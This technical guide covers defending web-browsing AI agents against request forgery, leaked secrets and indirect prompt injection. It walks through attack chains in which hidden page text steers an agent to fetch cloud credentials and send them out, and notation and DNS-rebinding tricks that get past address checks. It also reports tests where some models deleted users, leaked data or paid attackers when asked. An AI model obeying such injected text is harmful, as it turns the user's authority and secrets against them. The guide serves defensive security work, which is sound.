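# Securing AI agents that browse the web: request forgery, leaked secrets and injected instructions

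## What a web-browsing agent exposes, and to whom

A web-browsing agent is a language model that can call tools to fetch pages or control a browser, and chooses its next step based on what it reads. Some agents, such as Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, work inside the user's own browser. Others control a browser from outside, or run on a company's server, where they fetch a page, extract a few facts and pass them on. People use them for tasks such as comparing prices, filling in forms, gathering sources and answering email.

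A web-browsing agent reads text written by strangers, sends requests from inside someone's network, and often holds passwords or private data. Three kinds of protection address these risks: checks on which addresses the agent may contact, measures that keep secrets away from the model and from outgoing requests, and guards against instructions hidden in pages. How much of each an agent needs depends on what it can access and who can supply text that it reads, so a builder has to work out both before choosing protections.

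### The agent loop

Take a research assistant that a small firm runs on a rented cloud machine. It has a fetch tool, which makes one HTTP request for a URL and returns the content without running a browser, and it has a full browser for pages that need one. It holds one API key, for a paid search service, and it can read and send the user's mail. The user asks it to compare three suppliers of laboratory glassware and to mail the result to a colleague. The work then goes round in a loop:

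1. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, joins the developer's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's task into one text, and sends that text to the model.
2. The model returns text of its own. If this text has the form of a tool call, say a fetch of a supplier's price list, the harness runs the call. The model itself never touches the network.
3. The harness adds the content of the page to the text so far and sends the whole of it back to the model.
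4. The model returns the next call, which may be another page or a search of the mailbox for old quotations. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of a call, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps.

With a browser, the third step takes one of two forms. Some harnesses turn the page into text and number its elements so that the model can name the button to click, while others send a screenshot and let the model give coordinates (Iqbal, 2026, *What It Is, Not What It Says*). *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, describes the order of steps as a main difference between agents and older software. Programmers largely fix that order in advance for a normal program, while an agent's order depends on the task and the input it receives along the way.

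A browsing agent also takes in pages written by strangers. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which a model takes its input. Harnesses put markers between the parts, and developers train models to give the parts different weight. But the markers are also tokens, and the trained weighting holds only most of the time. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the name comes from SQL injection, where a visitor types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Nobody has found an equally firm separation for a language model's input. As recently as October 2026, Iqbal wrote that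 defences inside the model reduce the problem without eliminating it.

Kai Greshake and colleagues showed in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023) that an attacker can leave instructions in a page or document that the application will later retrieve, without ever talking to the model directly. They called this indirect prompt injection.

### Three threats, and one page that uses them all

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a server send a request to an address that the server can reach but the attacker cannot. Suppose the assistant fetches a price list, and the supplier's server redirects the request to 169.254.169.254, the address of the metadata service for the assistant's own cloud machine. That service can hand out temporary credentials for the firm's cloud account. SSRF is older than language models, and a redirect like this works without one. An agent makes SSRF easier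 because it takes addresses from the pages it reads, so anyone who can write a page can suggest an address.

A secret is a value that grants access, such as an API key, password, session cookie or token. Secret leakage happens when a secret ends up somewhere it should not be, which can occur without an attacker. For example, if the developer puts the search key into the standing instructions so that the model can use it, and the harness logs all the text it sends, anyone who can open the logs has the key.

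Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that the agent will read, so that it acts for the attacker. For example, a glassware supplier might add white text on a white background to its page, instructing AI readers to rank its products first. The user sees an ordinary page, but the agent's comparison favours that supplier.

One hostile page can combine request forgery, leaked secrets and injected instructions. The attacker publishes a page of glassware prices and gets it ranked high in search results. Hidden text on the page tells the agent to fetch current discounts from a second address, which is actually the metadata service's. The harness runs the call like any other. If the metadata service answers a plain request, the credentials come back as page content, and the harness includes them in the text it sends to the model at every later step. Another hidden instruction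 tells the agent to fetch a URL on the attacker's server, with the previous result in the query string. The attacker can then read the credentials in that server's log, while the user may still get a decent price comparison. This last step is called exfiltration, which means moving private data to a place the attacker can read.

The harness permits each call in the chain for legitimate reasons, and a check at any of several points would have broken the chain. A rule against internal addresses stops the second fetch, and a rule on outgoing data might stop the third. But the hidden text would still be in the model's input and the agent would still have access to the mailbox, so an attacker who can't get the cloud credentials can ask for last month's mail instead.

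### Drawing up the threat model

Four lists are enough to start a threat model for an agent.

A web-browsing agent is exposed to everyone who can write what it reads. On a modern page, that is seldom only the site's owner, because advertisers, comment authors and the makers of embedded widgets write parts of it too. Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 on each of the thousand most popular sites. The browser does not reliably separate their contributions from the site's own. On the 1,270 real pages in Iqbal's test, its standard bookkeeping attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself, because it treats whatever a third-party script adds to a page as the site's content. The research assistant is also exposed to anyone who knows the user's email address. If the firm adds an MCP server, a program that offers tools to an agent through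 the Model Context Protocol, the assistant is exposed to the server's maker as well. Kim and colleagues describe attackers who put instructions into a tool's name or description, which the model reads before it opens any page.

The second list covers what the agent can reach from the machine it runs on. A cloud machine can typically connect to the public web, the metadata service, programs listening on the same machine, and any internal databases or administration pages on its network. The assistant's designer had only the public web in mind, so it is better to make this list by trying connections than by reading the design document.

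The third thing to list is what the agent holds. For this assistant, that means the search key, the mailbox token, any browser cookies, the mail itself, and the machine's own cloud identity, which is easy to forget because nobody gave it to the agent on purpose. The list should note what each secret permits and on whose behalf because, as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains, a valid credential lets an agent into a system without settling which actions anyone has authorized there. The assistant needs to send one message, but a typical mailbox token would let it read and delete ten years of mail.

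The last list covers the ways data can get out. One is sending mail. Willison counts any tool that can make an HTTP request, even one that only loads an image, as well as a link that the agent shows and the user clicks. By that standard, the fetch tool can leak data, even though it is meant for retrieving content.

The builder then takes each writer on the first list and looks for a path through the other lists that could end in damage, assuming that the model will obey whatever it reads. Iqbal makes the same assumption. A good model refuses most injected instructions, but the assumption is sensible for planning because it shows what the rest of the system must withstand when the model obeys one. A path from "stranger who sends mail" through "mailbox" to "fetch tool" is one finding, and a path from "comment author" to "metadata service" is another. Iqbal also assumes that the site's owner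 is honest, which suits a defence built around third parties on reputable sites but is not safe for an assistant that opens whatever a search engine returns.

### The same lists for three deployments

The lists change a good deal with the place where the agent runs.

| | Server-side fetcher | Personal agent on a laptop | Agent in a logged-in browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes its input | Page owners, and whoever supplies the URLs | Web authors, mail senders, authors of downloaded files, tool makers | Every party with content on an open page |
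| What it reaches | Internal network, metadata service | Files, local programs, home or office network | Every site where the user has an account |
| What it holds | API keys, the machine's cloud identity | Saved tokens, login keys, documents | Session cookies, stored addresses and cards |
| How data gets out | Outgoing requests, the returned text | Requests, mail, shell commands | Forms, posts, purchases, links |
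| Main danger | SSRF | Leaked secrets and destructive commands | Misuse of the user's own authority |

A server-side fetcher that only summarises pages can still expose a firm's internal data. It sits inside the firm's network, and if it accepts any URL, it will fetch internal ones and return what it finds. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Forcepoint consider a browser AI that can only summarise low-risk, and are concerned instead about agents that can send mail, run terminal commands or make payments. That seems right for injection, since the worst a hidden instruction can do to a pure summary is falsify it, but it doesn't cover request forgery.

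A laptop usually has no metadata service, so the remaining SSRF targets are the router's settings page and programs that accept connections only from the same machine. Files become the main exposure because the agent runs under the user's account and can read whatever the user can, including the login keys that developers keep in their home directories. Kim and colleagues name unauthorized code execution and tampering with the workspace as the primary risks for coding agents, and broad access to the whole system as the primary risk for agents that operate a desktop.

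An attacker doesn't need to steal a secret from a logged-in browser, because the browser automatically attaches the user's cookies to each request. An agent that clicks "transfer" on a bank's page therefore acts as the customer. Browsers have long had rules against such attacks, such as the same-origin policy, which keeps code from one origin (the scheme, host and port of a page) from reading or acting on the content of another. Iqbal explains that an agent undoes these rules because its harness flattens everything on the page into one text or one image. The model reads an advertisement next to the site's own checkout button, and the advertisement can then cause the agent to click the button. This makes the agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its principal's authority on behalf of someone who has none. The attack doesn't require a software flaw. Iqbal reports that when researchers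 asked Comet to buy a watch from a fake Walmart shop, in some runs it filled in the stored address and card details and completed the purchase without asking.

OpenAI's Atlas browser has a mode in which the agent works without the user's credentials. In October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended this mode for any task that doesn't need an account, and advised people to use the logged-in mode only for well-defined actions on very trusted sites. Willison, who quotes this advice on his weblog, approved of the first recommendation but thought the second leaves a security decision to users, who have repeatedly shown that they are in no position to make it.

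### Two rules of thumb

The two rules in common use are both quick ways to read the four lists. The older one is Willison's "lethal trifecta". An agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally can leak the data to whoever controls the content. Willison argues that the model cannot reliably tell whose instruction it is reading, because everything reaches it as a single stream of tokens. Since the model also does not behave the same way every time, a warning in the prompt helps only some of the time. Vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, but he considers that a failing grade in web security, where attackers can keep rephrasing. He therefore advises people who combine tools themselves never to give one agent all three properties.

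A web-browsing agent has to send a request to read a page, and if the model chooses the address, the address can carry data. An agent with an unrestricted fetch tool can therefore read untrusted content and send data out by default. The only open question is whether it also has access to private data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the test. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

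- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- B: it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions. Meta took the form of the rule partly from Willison and partly from the Chromium browser project. Since 2019, Chromium's guidelines have told programmers to combine at most two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege (Willison, 2025, in *Chromium Docs*). Meta's reasoning is that a serious attack has to pass from A through B to C, so removing any one of the three stops it, however cleverly the injection is worded.

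One of Meta's worked examples is close to the glassware assistant. It is a research assistant that browses arbitrary sites (A) and fills in forms on them (C), so it has to give up B: its browser runs in a sandbox with no saved sessions, and it gets little private information beyond the user's request. A second example, a travel assistant, keeps the private data. In exchange a human confirms every booking, and the agent may open only URLs that came from trusted sources, never ones that it has put together itself. The glassware assistant as described has A, B and C at once and fails the test. Its owner could take the mailbox away. Or the assistant could do its research first, without mail, and then lose its web access for good before the mailbox opens, a one-way switch that Meta allows. The hidden instructions would still be in the model's input at that point, so the message to the colleague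 would have to wait as a draft until the user had read it. (Designs that give reading and planning to separate models try to avoid this choice.)

Willison liked the new rule and noted that the old one, the trifecta, covers only data theft, while a misled agent can do other harm, some of it worse. But Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". One of those pairs is untrustworthy input and the power to change things, and an agent with both can do damage without seeing anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that do not matter. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

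The reply holds, but it depends heavily on knowing what counts as B. A team could remove the mailbox and the search key from the assistant and classify it as having only A and C, even though it could still fetch cloud credentials from the metadata service with one request. The rule gives the wrong answer whenever the list of what the agent holds is incomplete. Meta also notes that users approve warnings without reading them, that the rule doesn't address false statements in the agent's answer, and that it fits badly with agents that work in the background, where nobody is there to approve anything.

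### Injections on the live web

Neither rule deals with how often an agent will actually meet a hostile page. Several groups tried to find out in 2026.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) gives the most complete count of injections on web pages. The team searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. This sample covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, and the search returned 27,860 matches. Many were tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups, by whether the text worked as an instruction to a machine. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages in every million. Searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines, brought the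 total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. These additional injections can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the team found them by searching specifically for injections.

Most of these injections were written by people who wanted bots to leave them alone. The team could give one injection several labels, so the counts overlap. Of the injections, 8,469 try to make the model produce rubbish, 4,093 forbid the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 try to make a bot give itself away. Another 1,521 promote a product, a source or a person. Only 13, on ten hosts, are requests for secrets or for the developer's instructions, while 157 contain commands of the kind that would delete a database. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections, and 1.8% came from visitors' comments. Most were hidden from human readers in HTTP headers,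 HTML comments, metadata or invisible text. The team found year-old archived copies of some pages, and 65.8% of those pages already had an injection then.

Khodayari and colleagues then gave 100 of the injected pages to 13 models, in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs when given plain text and 1.1% when given HTML. With plain text, the rate for small models reached 8%. The researchers think markup helps because it shows the model that a passage is hidden, whereas stripping the tags makes the passage look like any other sentence. Many fetch tools strip the tags to save tokens. Part of HTML's advantage is spurious, since a fifth of the HTML runs failed, mostly because the page was too long for the model. The models had no tools, so the test measured distorted summaries, not harmful actions.

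Google searched the same archive in a similar way. It matched phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the results, then had people check them. Google reported that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the figure is hard to interpret because it published no count of pages. Most of what the researchers found was pranks, advice to AI summarisers, promotion and attempts to keep bots out. The few attempts to steal data were crude, and the researchers saw no significant use of the more advanced methods published in 2025.

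The injections that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team found in the company's own detections were more malicious. Irrelevant output was again the most common aim, at 28.6%, but in 14.2% of cases the aim was to destroy data and in 6.2% it was to trigger a payment. One page asked for a transfer of $5,000. Another, an advertisement for dubious "military" glasses, had 24 injections meant to get it past an AI system that reviews advertisements, though the team knew of no confirmed case in which this had worked. The company does not say how many pages the percentages are based on. Its data also come from a security vendor's products, which are likely to pick up more crime than a general crawl would. That may explain why 37.8% of the injections it found were in plain view, whereas Khodayari and colleagues judged about 87% of theirs to be invisible.

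Eight pages in a million is a low rate, but it is a minimum. Khodayari and colleagues searched text for known phrases, so they missed unfamiliar wording, most other languages, instructions inside images, pages behind a login, and sites that show the injection only to AI agents. An agent's exposure also depends on which pages it opens, and attackers can influence the search results it chooses from. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, found by the security company Zscaler, whose operators pushed their sites up the search rankings. One site posed as the documentation of a Python library and contained hidden instructions to pay a "license fee" in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested 26 models in an agent with a browser and a payment tool, and four of them paid, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, according to SC Media's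 *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning*. The fee was 0.0012 ether, a few dollars at most. Zscaler suspects that the attacker chose this amount to stay below the spending limits people set for their agents. The attacker's wallet had received some payments by then, but none for that amount.

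## Checking an address before the agent fetches it

In the glassware example, the harness sends any request that the model or a web server proposes, including one to the metadata service. A short piece of code between the tool call and the network can refuse such requests. This check is deterministic, meaning it gives the same result for the same input, but it is easy to get wrong. In 2026 the maintainers of several agent frameworks disclosed flaws in their checks, and one team needed three attempts to fix theirs.

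### The steps of the check

For a fetch tool, the check goes like this:

1. Parse the URL once and take the scheme, hostname and port from the result. Every later step, including the request itself, uses these parts. If the check and the HTTP client each parse the text for themselves, an attacker can look for a URL that they read differently.
2. Refuse every scheme except http and https. Some HTTP libraries also accept file addresses, and would return a file from the machine's own disk.
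3. Look up the hostname and collect all the addresses that DNS returns, both IPv4 and IPv6. Refuse the request if the lookup fails. This catches an innocent-looking name that points to an internal machine.
4. Compare each address with a list of ranges that are not part of the public internet, and refuse the request if even one address is on the list. A name can have several addresses, and the client may connect to any of them.
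5. Connect to an address that has just passed, without looking the name up again. Programmers call this pinning. The request still carries the hostname in its Host header, and an HTTPS client still checks the certificate against the hostname, so ordinary sites work as before. Pinning stops an attacker from changing the address after the check.
6. Switch off automatic redirects. When a server returns a redirect, treat the new location as a fresh URL and start again from the parsing, up to a fixed number of times. This stops a public server from passing the agent on to an internal address.

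The check only decides where a request may go, so it does not stop private data from leaving in the URL of a permitted request.

Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, had no such check until February 2026. MITRE's *Pydantic AI Affected by Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in URL Download Handling* (2026), the official record of the flaw, CVE-2026-25580, lists its severity as 8.6 out of 10. The flaw affected applications that accept a conversation history from outside users, such as web chats. A visitor could attach a "picture" whose URL was the address of the metadata service, and the server would download it, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2980* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source packages. The framework's own code did the downloading, so the visitor didn't have to persuade the model to do it.

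Version 1.56.0 added a check that follows the six steps closely. The check resolves the name, refuses the request if any of the addresses fails, connects to the first address, and follows at most ten redirects, checking each one. Glama, a directory of MCP servers, hosts a copy of the code.

### The ranges to block

Most programmers remember the private ranges that home and office networks use, but a usable blocklist is longer. The one below starts from Pydantic AI's and adds some ranges that it or other frameworks left out.

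| Range | What it is for | What a request could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.0/8 and ::1 | Loopback, the machine itself | Programs that trust anything on the same machine |
| 192.168.0.0/16, 172.16.0.0/12 and 10.0.0.0/8 | Home and office networks that use IPv4 | Databases, administration pages, routers |
| fc00::/7 | Private IPv6 networks | The same, and Amazon's IPv6 metadata address |
| 169.254.0.0/16 and fe80::/10 | Link-local, the same network segment | The metadata service on Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds |
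| 100.64.0.0/10 | Addresses that internet providers share among customers | Alibaba Cloud's metadata service |
| 0.0.0.0/8 | "This" network | On Linux, 0.0.0.0 leads to the machine itself |
| 198.18.0.0/15 | Performance tests of network equipment | Internal systems, where a firm has used the range for them |
| ::ffff:0:0/96, 2002::/16, 64:ff9b::/96 | IPv6 addresses with an IPv4 address inside | Any of the IPv4 targets above |

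OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, used a shorter list. The function behind its web_fetch tool checked for the well-known private ranges but let through addresses in several special-purpose ranges, such as 198.18.0.1, according to OSV's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* (2026). The impact was low because an attacker gains something only if the agent's network uses those addresses.

Some applications have to fetch from their own network. Pydantic AI has an option, allow-local, that lets a programmer permit local addresses for a given URL. Its maintainers promised that the metadata addresses would stay blocked even then, but that promise proved difficult to keep.

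### One address in several notations

The address 169.254.169.254 is a 32-bit number written as four bytes. As a single decimal number, it is 169 × 2²⁴ + 254 × 2¹⁶ + 169 × 2⁸ + 254 = 2852039166. The lookup functions on Linux accept that number in place of a hostname, so a request to it reaches the same machine.

IPv6 adds further notations, because engineers needed ways to carry IPv4 addresses across IPv6 networks. In hexadecimal the four bytes are a9, fe, a9 and fe. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-46678* gives three IPv6 addresses that contain them:

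- IPv4-mapped: ::ffff:169.254.169.254. The operating system itself turns this into an ordinary IPv4 connection.
- 6to4: 2002:a9fe:a9fe::. This leads to the IPv4 address only where the network has a 6to4 tunnel.
- NAT64: 64:ff9b::a9fe:a9fe. This needs a translator on the network, which is common where machines have only IPv6 addresses.

The next table shows how four checks handle these notations and an ordinary domain name. The crudest compares the hostname with the text "169.254.169.254". Another comes from PraisonAI, a framework for teams of agents. The other two are Pydantic AI's check after its first fix, once with default settings and once with local addresses allowed.

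| How the URL gives the address | Text comparison | PraisonAI | Pydantic AI, default | Pydantic AI, allow-local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimal number | misses | catches | catches | catches |
| IPv4-mapped IPv6 | misses | catches | catches | misses |
| 6to4 | misses | catches | catches | misses |
| NAT64 | misses | catches | misses | misses |
| Domain name whose DNS record holds the address | misses | misses | catches | catches |

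PraisonAI's maintainers had already repaired this guard once, by adding code for decimal, hexadecimal and octal numbers. The new code recognised every way of writing an address but never looked up names. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3535* (2026), the function returned "not blocked" for any text that was not a number, although its opening comment described it as catching names that resolve to internal targets. An attacker could register a domain and point it at the metadata service, or use a public DNS service such as nip.io, which returns whatever address the name itself contains. NVD's *CVE-2026-55526 Detail* gives 127.0.0.1.nip.io as a name that passed.

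Pydantic AI's check, by contrast, looked names up first, which turned the decimal number into its usual dotted form, but it then compared the result with the metadata addresses as text. With default settings this hardly mattered, because the check next compared the address with a list of private ranges. The allow-local option turned that list off and left only the text comparison, so the IPv6 notations got through. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2978* (2026) lists as affected only applications that use this option on untrusted URLs. But the default list in the copy of the code on Glama also lacks an entry for NAT64, so on a network that translates that notation, it would get through with default settings too.

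The maintainers' second repair, in version 1.99.0, unwrapped the three IPv6 notations before comparing, but it missed others, including a NAT64 prefix reserved for local use, prefixes that network operators choose for themselves, and an old tunnelling scheme called ISATAP. A third repair followed in version 1.102.0. The remaining danger was small by then because an ordinary cloud machine with both IPv4 and IPv6 does not route these forms, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-48782* (2026).

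A builder can avoid most of this by using a maintained library to classify addresses. PraisonAI's guard handled the IPv6 notations better than Pydantic AI's without any special code, because Python's standard address library already marks all of these wrappers as private or reserved. According to OSV, the library's two tests missed only one old IPv6 range, fec0::/10. Refusing every wrapper is simpler still, but it breaks browsing on networks that depend on NAT64, where every IPv4-only website appears under a NAT64 address. On those networks, the check has to extract the IPv4 address and classify it.

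### Changing the address after the check

Even a correct list doesn't help if the client connects to a different address from the one that was checked. An attacker can cause this mismatch with DNS rebinding. The attacker owns a domain and runs its DNS server, and so controls what each lookup returns. Every DNS answer includes a time to live, which is how long other machines may reuse it. The attacker sets this to zero so that the next lookup goes back to the attacker's server.

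WeKnora, a framework for searching and questioning documents, had this flaw in its web_fetch tool. Miggo, a security company, reproduces the report. With an invented domain, the attack runs as follows:

| Order | What happens on the agent's server | What the attacker's DNS server returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model calls web_fetch for prices.example | |
| 2 | The check looks up prices.example | A public address, valid for zero seconds |
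| 3 | The check approves the URL and passes it on unchanged | |
| 4 | A browser without a window opens the URL and looks up prices.example again | 127.0.0.1 |
| 5 | The browser connects to the agent's own server | |
| 6 | The harness returns the internal page to the model | |

The person who reported the flaw warned that the attack did not always work and might need several tries. An agent that retries failed fetches makes those tries automatically. HTTPS gives some protection, since an internal program can't normally present a certificate for the attacker's domain, but the attacker writes the URL and can choose plain HTTP. WeKnora's maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.3.0, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-30858*.

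Checking the address again just before the request narrows the gap but doesn't close it. PraisonAI's maintainers added a second check for webhooks, the addresses the framework notifies when a job ends. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55537* describes this check as blocking rebinding. But the HTTP client still does its own lookup afterwards, so an attacker's DNS server can count queries and return the public address for the first two and the internal one for the third. Only pinning removes the extra lookup. The webhook code also had a simpler fault. It accepted the URL when a lookup failed, so an attacker could make the DNS server fail during the check and recover in time for the request.

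OSV's advisory on the original flaw offers users of old Pydantic AI versions a filter with the same gap. The filter looks up each hostname and drops those that resolve to internal addresses. The framework then looks up the name again for the download, so the filter stops simple attacks but not rebinding. The filter also uses a lookup function that returns a single IPv4 address, so a name with a public IPv4 address and an internal IPv6 address passes.

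Proxy settings can also undo pinning. Many companies route outgoing traffic through a proxy, which programs find through environment variables such as HTTP_PROXY. OpenClaw pinned the address, but when one of these variables was set, it could send the request through the proxy instead of the pinned connection, according to OSV's *GHSA-8mvx-p2r9-r375* (2026). The proxy then chose the route, so the request could reach any internal machine the proxy had access to. Version 2026.3.2 keeps the pinned connection for untrusted URLs. A company that wants all its agents behind a proxy has to run the address check in the proxy, because the proxy makes the final connection.

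### Redirects, usernames and forgotten code paths

PraisonAI's web_crawl tool resolved hostnames correctly and refused internal addresses. It then passed the URL to an HTTP client that followed redirects without checking them (NVD's *CVE-2026-55524 Detail*). An attacker needed only a public web server that redirected to the metadata service, and the tool would return the credentials as page content. The client also resolved the hostname again, so DNS rebinding worked too. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55523*, which covers the redirect problem, classes it as a bypass of an earlier fix to the same tool. In version 1.6.58, the maintainers turned off automatic redirects, added a check at every hop and pinned the address, according to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55524*.

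PraisonAI already had the correct code in a third tool, for downloading files, which looked up hostnames, checked every address and did not follow redirects automatically. The crawler looked up hostnames but did not check redirects, and the page scraper did neither. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55526* calls this a patch gap because the maintainers had added hostname lookups to the crawler but not to the scraper.

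OpenClaw had one shared guard, which is the better design, but some attachment code in its Microsoft Teams integration fetched files directly and skipped the guard's lookup and pinning (OSV's *GHSA-7qf6-h84j-8fq4* (2026)). A reviewer should therefore search the whole program for code that opens a connection, including in features that people may not think of as browsing, such as link previews and file attachments.

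Parsing errors can defeat an allow-list, which is otherwise the stricter kind of rule. Browser Use, an open-source library that lets a model control a browser, has a setting that lists the only domains the agent may visit. A URL can also include a username and password before the hostname, followed by an @ sign. Browser Use took the part of the URL containing the username, password, hostname and port, cut it at the first colon, and treated the text before the colon as the domain. If an attacker put a permitted domain in place of the username, the URL passed the check, but the browser went to the host after the @ sign. The Python parser that Browser Use had already called provides the hostname as a separate field, so reading that field would have prevented the problem. OSV's *GHSA-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025) gives the flaw, CVE-2025-47241, a severity of 9.3. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents*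 (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025), published by the company whose researchers found the flaw, discusses it alongside prompt injection and credential theft in the same library.

### What scans of MCP servers found

These cases come from a handful of well-known projects, but there are far more MCP servers, and many of them fetch URLs. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) scanned 39,884 public repositories for command injection, SSRF and path traversal, which lets a caller read files outside the intended folder. Its program first traced how a tool's arguments reach risky functions, such as those that send requests. It then wrote and revised ordinary-language prompts until an agent called the tool in a way that triggered the flaw.

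The scan found 106 previously unknown flaws, or roughly one for every 376 repositories. Each had a working demonstration, and 67 had CVE numbers by the time of the paper. The total covers all three kinds of flaw, so the rate is not specific to SSRF. The total is also a minimum, because the scan counts only flaws it could exploit from start to finish. The scan also excludes tools that perform a dangerous operation by design. This may exclude tools that openly offer to fetch any URL, although they are the obvious SSRF risk for a builder.

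Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, instead collected 53 flaws in 45 servers from public reports. Only three were SSRF and four were DNS rebinding, while 27 were command injection. Repairs took 37 days on average and changed about 200 lines of code. Of the 41 repairs the team could examine, four left the flaw exploitable. One SSRF repair, in a server called Markdownify that converts web pages to plain text, added a test of the scheme and a test for private addresses. A user soon pointed out that the new test could be bypassed in every way already known to work on the code it came from.

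### Whether the model's own caution is enough

A well-trained model may refuse to fetch an internal address even if the harness would let it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, measured how often this happens. They built TicketOracle, a concert-ticket website with an AI assistant whose single tool fetches any URL. The same machine ran an administration service that accepted connections only from that machine and asked for no password. The experiment had five scenarios:

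- Port probe: the attacker asks the assistant to contact a port on its own machine, to learn whether a program is listening there.
- Data leak: the attacker asks for the page that lists users' addresses and telephone numbers.
- State change: the attacker asks for an address that deletes a user or an event.
- Blind request: the same kind of change, at an address that returns an empty page.
- Planted review: the attacker leaves instructions in a concert review, and an innocent user later asks what people thought of the concert.

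In April 2026 they ran each scenario ten times on each of seven models. The blind request counted as a success if the server's log showed that it had arrived. In the other scenarios, the assistant also had to repeat the result in its reply. They then repeated the tests with a stricter system prompt that listed the permitted URLs and told the model to refuse all others. This stopped every attack that came through the chat, so the last column gives results only for the planted review.

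| Successes out of ten | Port probe | Data leak | State change | Blind request | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
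| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never sent a forbidden request. Some other models refused only certain requests. GPT-oss would not reveal the user list and Gemini 3 Pro would not probe a port, but both deleted a user every time. A builder couldn't have predicted which requests a model would refuse from the harm involved, and the refusals could change with the model's next version.

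The relevant columns depend on who can talk to the agent. On a public website, an attacker can type into the chat, so the first four columns apply. The glassware assistant takes requests only from its owner, so attackers have to reach it through web pages, as in the planted review. Qwen and DeepSeek did much better against the planted review, which suggests they gave a stranger's review less weight than a user's request.

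With the stricter prompt, successful attacks on Llama rose from six to ten, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the hardening amplified the attack. The evidence for that is thin, because they also changed the planted review for this test, adding a false notice that the list of permitted URLs had grown. The ten trials also took place in one conversation, so each could influence the next. Claude's refusals, for instance, shrank from long explanations to almost single words. The result does show that when a list of permitted URLs is only text in a prompt, other text can override it. Enforcing the same list in the harness would have stopped Llama too.

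Shi and colleagues tried to make models more careful by changing tool descriptions. Of the 1,856 MCP tool descriptions they collected, only 7% mentioned any security restriction. Their system, SpellSmith, uses a tool's description and parameters to estimate what could go wrong, adds a warning to the description, and prompts the model to reconsider each call before the harness runs it. They tested it on GPT-4o with 792 attack prompts, many of which used known tricks for getting around a model's refusals.

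Without any defence, 506 of the 792 prompts worked at least once. A general warning about this class of flaw cut that to 225, and SpellSmith's specific warning cut it to 72. Asking the model to reconsider, with no warning, left 25. The specific warning and the reconsideration together left one. A warning about the wrong flaw left 101, fewer than half as many as the correct but general warning. So a good part of the effect probably comes from making the model wary of the tool, rather than from what the warning says. A wary model might also refuse legitimate work, which the attack success rates don't measure. GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, and SSRF accounted for only three of the flaws behind the prompts.

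Shi and colleagues present such descriptions as an alternative to repairing code, for servers that a builder cannot or would rather not change. That goes too far for SSRF, even if the numbers hold up on newer models. A model judges the text of a URL. The name is resolved afterwards, and the server may then redirect the request, or the address may change between two lookups. In the attacks on WeKnora and on PraisonAI's crawler, the model would have been given an ordinary public URL. In Pydantic AI's original flaw, the framework downloaded the file itself, so the model had no choice to make. A cautious model does help against cruder attempts, and a refusal in the log is a useful sign that somebody is attempting an attack. But the check has to work whatever URL the model requests.

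A harness can also limit what the model chooses. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend that an application like TicketOracle accept only an event identifier from the model and build the URL itself. The glassware assistant can do the same for its paid search service, since the harness knows the address and the model has to supply only the search words. The addresses of the suppliers' pages, however, come from search results and links that strangers wrote, so each one still has to go through the whole check.

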